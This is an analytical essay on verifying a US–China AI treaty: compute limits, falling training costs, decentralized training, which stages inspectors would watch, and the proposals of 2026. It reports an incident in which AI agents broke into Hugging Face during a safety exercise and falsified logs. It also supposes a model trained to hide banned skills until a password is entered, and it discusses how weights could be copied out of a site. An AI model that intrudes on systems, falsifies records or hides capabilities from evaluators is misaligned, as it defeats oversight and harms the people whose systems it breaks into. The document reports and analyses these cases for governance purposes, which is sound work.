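A treaty has to account for the possibility that a government orders a violation and controls the records, so the draft treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors inside the facility for any declared run above 10²² FLOP. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing after the developer had disclosed its code and data. The draft also protects whistleblowers and provides for challenge inspections within 24 hours of a request's approval.

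The draft treaty's approval requirement for inspections is a serious weakness. Approval requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which no state can do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If either suspected the other of fine-tuning a banned model at a hidden site, it would have to rely on its own intelligence services to find out. The draft's remedies are then sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

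## How does the balance shift over time?

The draft treaty's limits are fixed, but developers can achieve more with 10²⁴ FLOP every year because better algorithms and data reduce the computing that each capability requires. Work that needs a huge data centre today will therefore become possible at smaller sites, where inspectors would struggle to find it. Meanwhile, the leading developers use more computing every year, so the newest capabilities will probably keep appearing at very large sites.

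### Wider access behind a moving frontier

In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons for such falls. Chips improve, and the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improve, and the number of operations required for the photograph test halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. A compute threshold counts operations, so only better algorithms weaken it, by achieving the same result with fewer operations, but both improvements help somebody trying to break an agreement.

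Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the biggest spenders. In their example, a large developer is the first to train a model with a new capability. Later a mid-sized company can afford to do the same, and eventually an individual can. By then the large developer is well ahead again.

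The biggest spenders also keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. More recently, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Suppose that over the next year frontier compute grows 4.5-fold and better methods make each operation six times as effective. Next year's largest run would then be equivalent to using this year's methods with 27 times the compute of this year's largest run. A developer whose compute stayed the same would get only a sixfold improvement.

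Frontier training could therefore stay concentrated while the ability to train less advanced models spreads, as long as the largest runs keep growing. Epoch AI thinks the difficulty of moving data between chips could limit runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although developers may find ways around it. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, runs would go from the example's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to that size in about two and a half years.

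Some capabilities have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little to gain and let other developers catch up. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the large developers' lead offers less protection against it.

### How long before a frontier capability falls below a limit?

If a capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes:

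**C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ**

Falling from C₀ to a limit L takes a time of ln(C₀ / L) ÷ ln(g). The example frontier run is 500 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so falling to that limit takes ln(500) ÷ ln(g).

Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to 60. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others put it at about 3, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put it at about 6, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a member of its technical governance team, found 16 or 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is about 10.

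| Yearly gain (*g*) | Source | Years for 5 × 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and others, 2024 | 5.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 2.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.2 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 |

By then, about 290 H100s could train the model in 100 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost $1.4 million, compared with about $700 million today.

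The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers only pretraining and stops before developers began training models to reason at length. MIRI's estimates include post-training and track whichever model reached a given score with the least compute. Ho and colleagues look mainly at the most capable models of each period and leave out distilled ones. Their estimate rose from 6 to 9 when they looked instead at the models with the most efficient methods.

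The data are also thin. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability equals *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*, where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The yearly gain is then:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A small change in *k* greatly changes the estimated gain. The Llama 2 models alone give a gain of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. MIRI's method avoids this step, but it fits a separate line to the models at each capability level, often with only a few points. Epoch AI notes that this kind of fit has occasionally given absurd results, such as a gain of 30,000 times a year.

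A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 60× was too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. The same reader thought 3× was too low because it leaves out distillation and post-training. MIRI's author expects about 20× for the next year, with an 80 per cent chance of between 2× and 200×. Ho's 80 per cent range is 2× to 50× a year, and at those rates the 500-fold fall would take between nineteen months and nine years.

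Distillation makes the fastest estimates of falling costs a poor guide to some agreements. A developer can catch up cheaply by learning from a stronger model that already exists. If states agreed to stop training stronger models, developers would have none to learn from, and the cost of reaching a banned capability would probably fall more slowly.

The formula also assumes that *g* is the same every year and for runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and most individual changes saved less than half the compute. The big gain came from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that gain grew with scale. An older design needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest standard, and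 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

If new methods help large training runs most, the compute needed for a capability may fall more slowly once a small run is enough. Epoch AI calculates that the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of only 2.23 a year for runs of around 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the 500-fold fall would take almost eight years. But the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. They also didn't measure improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the recent progress.

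### Training without one big data centre

Inspectors could also lose sight of pretraining if developers no longer needed to do it in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a training run normally exchange updates several times a second, which is difficult over long distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two possible alternatives to training in one place. Large companies could link their own data centres, or many small participants could train a model together over the internet.

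Linking large data centres for a single training run would make verification harder but not hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a 10-gigawatt run across ten 1-gigawatt sites. Each site would still use more electricity than San Diego, so inspectors could find them but would need to add up the computation done at all ten. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split runs this way.

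Training runs over the internet are much smaller. The largest described here is Covenant-72B, which its developers said in March 2026 was the largest collaborative run yet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two earlier runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. *Agora* (2026) describes a later but smaller run, Pluralis-8B, which mostly used consumer graphics cards. The table gives each run's compute, calculated from its parameter and token counts.

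| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Compared with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 1/8,300 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 over the run, about 17 at a time | 1/1,050 |
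| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 | 1/19,000 |

Each Covenant-72B participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Its training worked like this:

1. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 20 minutes.
2. It kept only the largest changes to the weights and compressed them by a factor of 146.
3. A validator tested samples of the changes, rejected those that didn't seem to help, and chose up to 20 participants' work.
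4. Everybody downloaded the chosen changes, applied them and started again.

The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips training Covenant-72B spent about 94.5 per cent of the time computing, compared with 82.1 per cent for INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 of Llama 2 70B, a similarly sized model that Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

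The method probably needs faster connections than Lidin and colleagues suggest, though. They report downloads at 500 megabits a second. At their stated compression, one participant's changes would take up about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 17 sets at that speed would take nine minutes. They report 70 seconds, which would make more sense if they meant 500 megabytes a second, eight times as fast.

This also makes it hard to add participants. With 1,000 participants, each would have to download about 2,000 gigabytes after every 20 minutes of training, which would take over an hour even on the faster connection. A better way of combining the changes might solve this, but nobody in these studies has trained a frontier-sized model over the internet.

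Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had fifteen months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, barely faster than growth at the frontier. If it continued, and the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a training run over the internet could match the capability of the example frontier run in about two years. Two data points are very weak evidence for such a trend, but the calculation shows why internet runs that are now a thousand times too small to match it still matter to an agreement meant to last a decade.

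The draft treaty would treat Covenant-72B's participants as one cluster, because they worked on one job together. Finding them would be harder, since each participant's eight chips are close to the capacity that the treaty would let people keep undeclared. This run was easy to find because it recruited in public and recorded its participants on a blockchain. A government wouldn't advertise a secret run, although each site would still download more than 2,000 gigabytes a day. An inspector who found one site might learn even less if the run used *Agora*'s method, because no participant ever holds the complete weights.

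### More capability without more pretraining

A limit on training compute also weakens if developers find other ways to improve a model. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 was ahead on Ho and colleagues' capability scale by about as much as the frontier normally advances in a year. A compute limit set between the two would have banned only the weaker model.

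But large training runs still matter. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than its predecessor, and over longer periods the most capable models have generally been those trained with the most compute. A developer that improves its post-training can apply the same methods to a larger model.

Daley argues that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by doing more computing per question, without a new training run. Rare, valuable uses, such as a few hours spent searching for a flaw in one piece of software, could need relatively little computing, but wider use would still need the large amounts described earlier.

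That obstacle is shrinking too. According to Epoch AI's list of its latest work, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. An inspector who counted only operations would underestimate the growth in agent capacity, because running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips.

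AI-assisted research could change the calculation most, by raising *g*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems do even better research. Progress could then be very fast without any new chips, and existing rules could quickly become insufficient. If AI research raised the yearly gain from 6 to 60, the 500-fold fall would take eighteen months instead of three and a half years.

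The evidence so far is mixed. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming project added code that would normally take very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. But in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capability index, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Capable AI researchers alone would also not be enough to sustain a feedback loop. Progress would keep accelerating by itself only if extra research improved software enough, and Epoch AI reports that estimates of this effect fall on both sides of the threshold. Even millions of AI researchers would have to divide up their work and recombine the results, and some improvements may show their value only in large experiments. If so, control of large computing sites would still slow the loop, but it would do so much less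 if researchers could test most improvements in small experiments.

### How rockets and satellites changed

Two cases in Vaynman and Volpe show that verification can get easier or harder over time. Rockets became easier to verify around 1970, once many missiles stood in silos that looked nothing like civilian launch centres. Space technology became harder to verify at about the same time, as armed forces and companies found more uses for satellites. The failed attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons all came after this change.

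AI could follow either path, or both. Developers might do their largest pretraining runs at specialised sites, separate from the computers that serve customers, which would make those runs easier to monitor. Governments could make this a condition of approval. But as AI spreads through business and the armed forces, each inspection becomes more sensitive, as happened with satellites. Reinforcement learning also mixes training with inference, and linked data centres can split one run across many buildings.

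The rocket case is only partly reassuring. States had their own reason to build silos, which satellites could recognise, because silos helped protect missiles from attack. A government that wanted to hide AI training would have no such reason to keep it at one conspicuous site.

### Lowering the limit every year

If a capability comes to take less compute to train, the parties could lower the limit to match. Suppose they ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and want to keep the same capability out of reach. The table shows how many H100s it would take to complete a run at the limit in 100 days as the limit fell.

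| Years after the agreement | Limit falls 3× a year | Limit falls 6× a year | Limit falls 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 | 110 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 | 7 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 | Less than 1 |

After one year at the middle rate, a run at the limit would need fewer than the 5,000 chips used earlier to illustrate large-scale work. After three years, it would need a site close to the size that the draft treaty describes as likely to be quite difficult to find. **Lowering the limit keeps the rule relevant, but verification then resembles biological arms control instead of chemical inspection.** It would also ban more and more ordinary research.

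The parties would also have trouble agreeing how far to lower the limit. They could not observe *g* directly, and published estimates differ too much to settle a dispute. Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret. The state with the best methods would therefore be best placed to know that the limit was too high, and might have good reason not to disclose it.

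Regular reviews would be a less automatic way to adjust the limit. The parties could test the most capable models trained just below the limit, rather than estimate efficiency, and lower it if those models came too close to a dangerous capability. This would detect improvements from any source, including post-training, but it would need reliable tests and access to unreleased models.

Reviews would have to be frequent. At a sixfold yearly gain, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow models equivalent to those that were 36 times over the limit when it was set. The parties could make the initial limit 36 times lower to leave room for this, but that would ban much more work from the start. Each review would also give the agreement's opponents another chance to call it unverifiable, which is how Daley's loop starts.

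### Using the delay

Pilz and colleagues suggest that if large developers reach a dangerous capability some time before others do, governments can use that time to prepare. Monitoring the largest runs would then be useful even if it couldn't contain the capability permanently.

Governments would first need warning of dangerous capabilities, so Pilz and colleagues want large developers to test their models for these and share the results. Developers could then use their strongest models for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before others could exploit them with weaker models. They would also have more computing power to run their models, which could help even if a rival's model were almost as good.

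Having the better model helps less where attack is easier than defence. Even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. For biological threats, Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which don't depend on having the better model.

The delay may be much shorter than the earlier calculations suggest, because they cover only the time before somebody could train an equivalent model from scratch with less compute. If a developer releases a model's weights, or somebody steals them, the delay ends immediately. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. Distillation can also shorten the delay. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving only trusted researchers access to the weights of dangerous models, since nobody can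 reverse a public release.

A strict ban also makes it harder to use the delay to prepare defences. Under an agreement that only requires warning, like Daley's, a few declared developers would reach a new capability first, and governments could study it. Under a ban that held for several years, no legal developer would have the stronger model. Falling compute requirements could then bring the capability within reach of several undeclared groups at about the same time, with no better model available for defence. The parties might accept that risk if they thought the first model would be uncontrollable, but they would need to prepare defences without having seen the capability.

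## Which stage must verification rest on?

Two governments could agree to warn each other about frontier training, to stop it, or to keep dangerous models from spreading, and inspectors would need to watch different things in each case. A state breaks a promise to announce large training runs as soon as it starts one in secret, but it may break an agreement against spreading dangerous models months after training ends, when somebody copies a file.

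### Five promises

The table compares five kinds of agreement. The time left to respond runs from when inspectors could first notice a violation to when its effects become hard to undo.

| What the parties promise | Stage to observe | Violation that matters | Time left to respond | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large runs | Pretraining and large post-training runs | Starting a large run without declaring it | Days to months, if inspectors notice during the run | Small jobs, and gains from extra inference |
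| A cap on new frontier capability | All large training, with tests of models near the cap | Training a model beyond the cap | Days to months for a large run, or hours if a small job is enough | Small modifications of permitted or released models |
| A slowdown of automated AI research | Inference and experiments inside developers | Using a restricted model to develop its successor | Weeks, and less as research speeds up | Work on hidden chips, or work passed off as safety research |
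| No spreading of dangerous models | Storage and transfer of weights | Publishing, selling or failing to protect the weights | Minutes to hours | Distillation, independent development, and models already released |
| No use of AI for particular purposes | Deployment | The banned use itself | Usually none | Secret uses, and uses nobody can trace to a state |

Advance notice can tolerate the most verification error. Daley calls it a weaker bargain than a cap, because both sides may go on developing AI. If inspectors miss a run, the other state loses time to prepare, whereas a missed run under a cap may produce the model the parties had agreed to prevent.

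Speed matters a great deal, though. Suppose inspectors compare chip use with declarations every 30 days, and each comparison has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret 100-day run. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of exposure is 75 per cent by day 60 and 87.5 per cent by day 90. A discovery on day 90 would leave the other state ten days to respond before the run ended. A run that used all of Colossus 2 could finish in about ten days, perhaps before the first comparison.

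Governments would also have to act on the warning. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that international inspectors can't punish anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency found in the 2000s that Iran had broken its nuclear commitments, but the deal that limited Iran's programme took effect only in 2016, and the United States left it two years later. After the OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, Russia blocked tougher measures at the UN Security Council. Diplomacy at that pace would be too slow to stop a training run. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

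**A cap on capability** requires inspectors to follow more of the training. Reinforcement learning could take a model past the cap after an entirely legal pretraining run, so inspectors would need to see large post-training runs too. The parties would also have to leave a margin for work too small to monitor:

**highest permitted capability = dangerous capability − the most that unmonitored work could add**

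The more small jobs can add to a model's capabilities, the further below the dangerous level the parties must set the cap, and the more harmless models it will ban. The experiments on fine-tuning and distillation described earlier measure how much small jobs can add, so an error in them could lead the parties to set the cap too high or too low.

Under **a slowdown of automated research**, violations would happen during inference, when AI systems do the work that leads to the next model, rather than during training. Inspectors who found a site running 30,000 agents would still have to know what the agents were working on. Even that might not reveal a violation, because a method for finding out why a model makes mistakes could serve a safety team or help the developer build a more capable model. A cruder rule could keep a new model off research computers for a fixed period. That would be easier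 to check, but it would also delay safety research.

A slowdown can tolerate gaps in monitoring better than a cap can. Harack and colleagues imagine a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80 per cent of a state's chips. If the state had five million H100-equivalents, a million would go unmonitored. Under a slowdown, those chips could support roughly a fifth of the research the state could otherwise do, but under a cap they could carry out almost seven of the example frontier runs at once.

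A ban on spreading models leaves almost no time to stop a violation. Somebody with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a trillion-parameter model's 2,000 GB of weights in 27 minutes. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone can see the violation, but nobody can reverse it. The ban would therefore have to rely on preventing the copy.

Limiting how fast data can leave the building is one way to gain time. Harack and colleagues cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart that inference needs very little external bandwidth. At four bytes per token, the 30,000 agents in the earlier example would produce about 6 megabytes of text a second. At that rate, copying the weights would take almost four days even if the site sent nothing else.

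**A ban on particular uses** depends on facts that inspectors may be unable to learn from the chips or the model. Harack and colleagues give the example of hacking. A security tester and a criminal can send a model identical requests, so no rule about how developers create the model can separate them. The researchers rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

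### Where to put the weight

The usual argument for concentrating on large training runs is that they come first and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Harack and colleagues add that strict control of even one stage can make later stages much easier to govern. For example, they say that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment can limit who reaches a given level of capability. Strict control of training could prevent anyone from creating models above a certain size, or models with strong chemical, biological or nuclear skills. Control of training data might produce models safe enough to release openly, although they say it is unclear whether current methods can achieve this.

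They also give a strategic reason to watch development more closely than use. Judging from history, states are wary of detailed rules on the weapons they would fight with, but somewhat more willing to accept rules on what they build in peacetime. Two rivals could agree to do major development in large data centres at known locations and use small, movable ones only for inference. A state that left the agreement would expose its development sites to attack, but much of its capacity to run AI in a war would survive, so its rival would have less to gain from striking first.

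However, the argument from strict control works better for a cap than for advance notice. If a cap works, nobody trains the banned model, so there is nothing to steal. An agreement on notice would also need good security for the weights, because developers could legally train dangerous models as long as they declared them, and those models can then spread through theft or careless release. Harack and colleagues themselves regard rules on early stages as too blunt to solve every problem.

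Another position is that inspectors should cover all large data-centre computation, whether the owner calls it training or inference. Harack and colleagues test their proposals against four pessimistic assumptions that make training alone look too narrow:

- Developers can train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
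- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

If the first assumption is right, inspectors need to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If the second is right, any fixed amount of computing becomes more dangerous each year. If the last two are right, inspectors can't simply leave the most sensitive buildings alone. Harack and colleagues think their design could work even if all four assumptions hold, and would be easier to use if some don't.

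Verifying several stages also gives inspectors more than one chance to catch a violation. If an agreement banned certain training data, inspectors could later test the model for skills it could have learned only from that data. A developer might respond by training the model to show those skills only after someone enters a password.

A third approach concentrates on release and the security of weights. Developers of closed models already want to prevent theft, so governments can improve security without first agreeing on inspections. But this security doesn't stop a government from ordering its own company to hand over the weights. Verifying another country's security is also awkward, since an inspector who learned how a site protected its weights would know how to attack it.

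Vaynman and Volpe advise states to regulate observable behaviour. Hickey's finding that civilian and military work are hard to tell apart at every stage helps explain why this is attractive. The computers that run climate models can also run simulations for military planning. After training, a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help to sort battlefield casualties, and somebody could fine-tune a commercial logistics model to manage military supplies. At deployment, armed forces may still have to adapt the system, test it and connect it to their own equipment, and another state is more likely to notice this work the longer it takes.

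A rule about purpose is therefore hard to verify at any stage, but a rule about behaviour avoids this problem only if outsiders can see what happened and who did it. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The victim of such an intrusion may notice it without knowing whether a state ordered it, a company allowed it or a model did it unprompted.

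Of these approaches, **covering all large data-centre computation is the best foundation for a treaty**. The same chip register and inspectors could support advance notice, a cap and a slowdown. Inspectors who looked only for training could miss automated research and most of a large reinforcement learning run. This approach is more intrusive, since the computers that serve customers also hold private conversations and perhaps military work. Two states that want only advance notice might reasonably accept a narrower system to avoid that intrusion.

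### Models nobody can recall

Even perfect inspection of future training wouldn't cover the models people have already downloaded. A state could join an agreement, allow inspectors into every large data centre and secretly improve an old open-weight model. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier, so the state would have a strong starting point. If it could reach a banned capability from there with small computing jobs, inspectors at large data centres would be in the wrong place to detect the violation.

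How much a ban on training stronger models helps after a weaker one has been released depends on the danger. If the released model can already help a novice make a known pathogen, the ban does nothing about that, and governments would have to rely on other defences, such as DNA screening. The ban would still limit the risk from automated AI research, because a model that can do some of a researcher's work is less dangerous than one that can replace the whole laboratory.

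Whether inspectors can detect later modification also depends on its scale. Nobody can monitor a fine-tuning run that takes an afternoon, but large-scale reinforcement learning needs a huge site, whether the starting model is old or new. Inspectors could find that site as long as the agreement covered large post-training runs.

Limiting new models also affects what people can later download, steal or distil. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if limits within the United States made American companies' models less capable, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal, and worse algorithms to steal. The same applies between the parties to an international agreement, since no one can leak a model that was never trained. A cap agreed today would leave open-weight models near the level the frontier had reached four months earlier,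 while waiting two years to agree one would allow them roughly two more years of progress.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because researchers would keep finding better ways to modify old models, so those models' abilities wouldn't stay at today's level. If small jobs eventually brought a released model up to the cap, inspecting frontier training would no longer keep that capability out of reach. OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss-120b much better at hacking suggests such improvements can be difficult, but people now have better models to start from.

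### Proposals by December 2026

In 2026, governments discussed incidents and uses, while developers and researchers proposed limits on capability and on automated research. The table shows what a verifier would need to observe in each case.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What a verifier would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed, with important details unpublished | Serious failures or attacks, mostly during inference |
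| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to the US Treasury secretary | Military use |
| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment; its chief executive proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 | Inference inside developers |
| Capability thresholds tied to safety | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, without values | Large training runs, and tests of the resulting models |
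| Common limits based partly on perplexity | Proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, without values | Models during and after pretraining |
| Ten-year stop on frontier training through new chips | Proposed by academic researchers | Chip factories, and existing chips that can train models |
| Permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI | Bill proposed in the US Congress | Training and tests of the most capable models |

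Much of the debate concerned "pacing", which Lifland and colleagues define as controlling when developers in a given place create AI above a specified level of capability. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing (reported in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They did not ask for an immediate limit.

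Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued in September that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants independent evaluators to work inside frontier companies with access similar to an employee's, and wants any agreement with authoritarian governments to address the risk of secret cheating.

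At the end of November, Amodei set out principles for a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and that regulators could block training, internal use or release. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing. A developer could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days after training it, except for safety work.

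Evaluators inside the company could plausibly check a rule like this, because they could ask staff what a project was for and read the code. Chemical inspectors have far less access. To verify the same rule, the United States and China would each have to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading laboratories, which would bring back a severe form of Daley's loop.

Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter. The company says that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI systems are improving themselves. If every wait delayed the next generation by its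 full length, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and six waits of the legal minimum would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. Outsiders would struggle to confirm the postponement from a data centre's electricity use, because the same chips could be serving customers or post-training an existing model.

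OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)**

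Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, and a better model would score lower.

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit accounts for better algorithms and data. Developers can also measure perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop before they reach the limit. Inspectors would need to run the real model on text the developer hadn't trained it on, and to allow for the different ways models divide text into tokens. The larger weakness is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity would therefore work mainly as a check on pretraining, and the "other measurements" would have to cover what comes after.

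A group of more than two dozen researchers wants to build the limit on training into hardware. In an interview in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a halt to frontier training lasting perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips that could still run existing models.

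This would let inspectors focus on a few factories, but they would also have to account for the millions of training-capable chips already sold. Inference-only chips could also do most of the computation for reinforcement learning, while a smaller number of older chips updated the weights. Holliday suggests restricting the new chips to approved models, which could prevent this use because every update creates an unapproved model.

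Some American lawmakers think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But a country that could reliably verify that its rivals had stopped would have less reason to keep going.

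The governments have agreed to much less. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

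Neither step requires inspectors. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, if they accept the chance that the other side will misuse that knowledge. They don't think states can yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems, and say only that "maybe" they could after five years of serious effort. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Until they agree, each can decide for itself what counts as an incident.

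The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

Bessent describes that agreement in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), referring first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The broader version could cover a drone choosing a target, but the narrower one might not. Either would be very difficult to verify, because an outside observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether an officer approved it, or whether the officer had time to do more than accept a machine's recommendation.

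Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than September's modest results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
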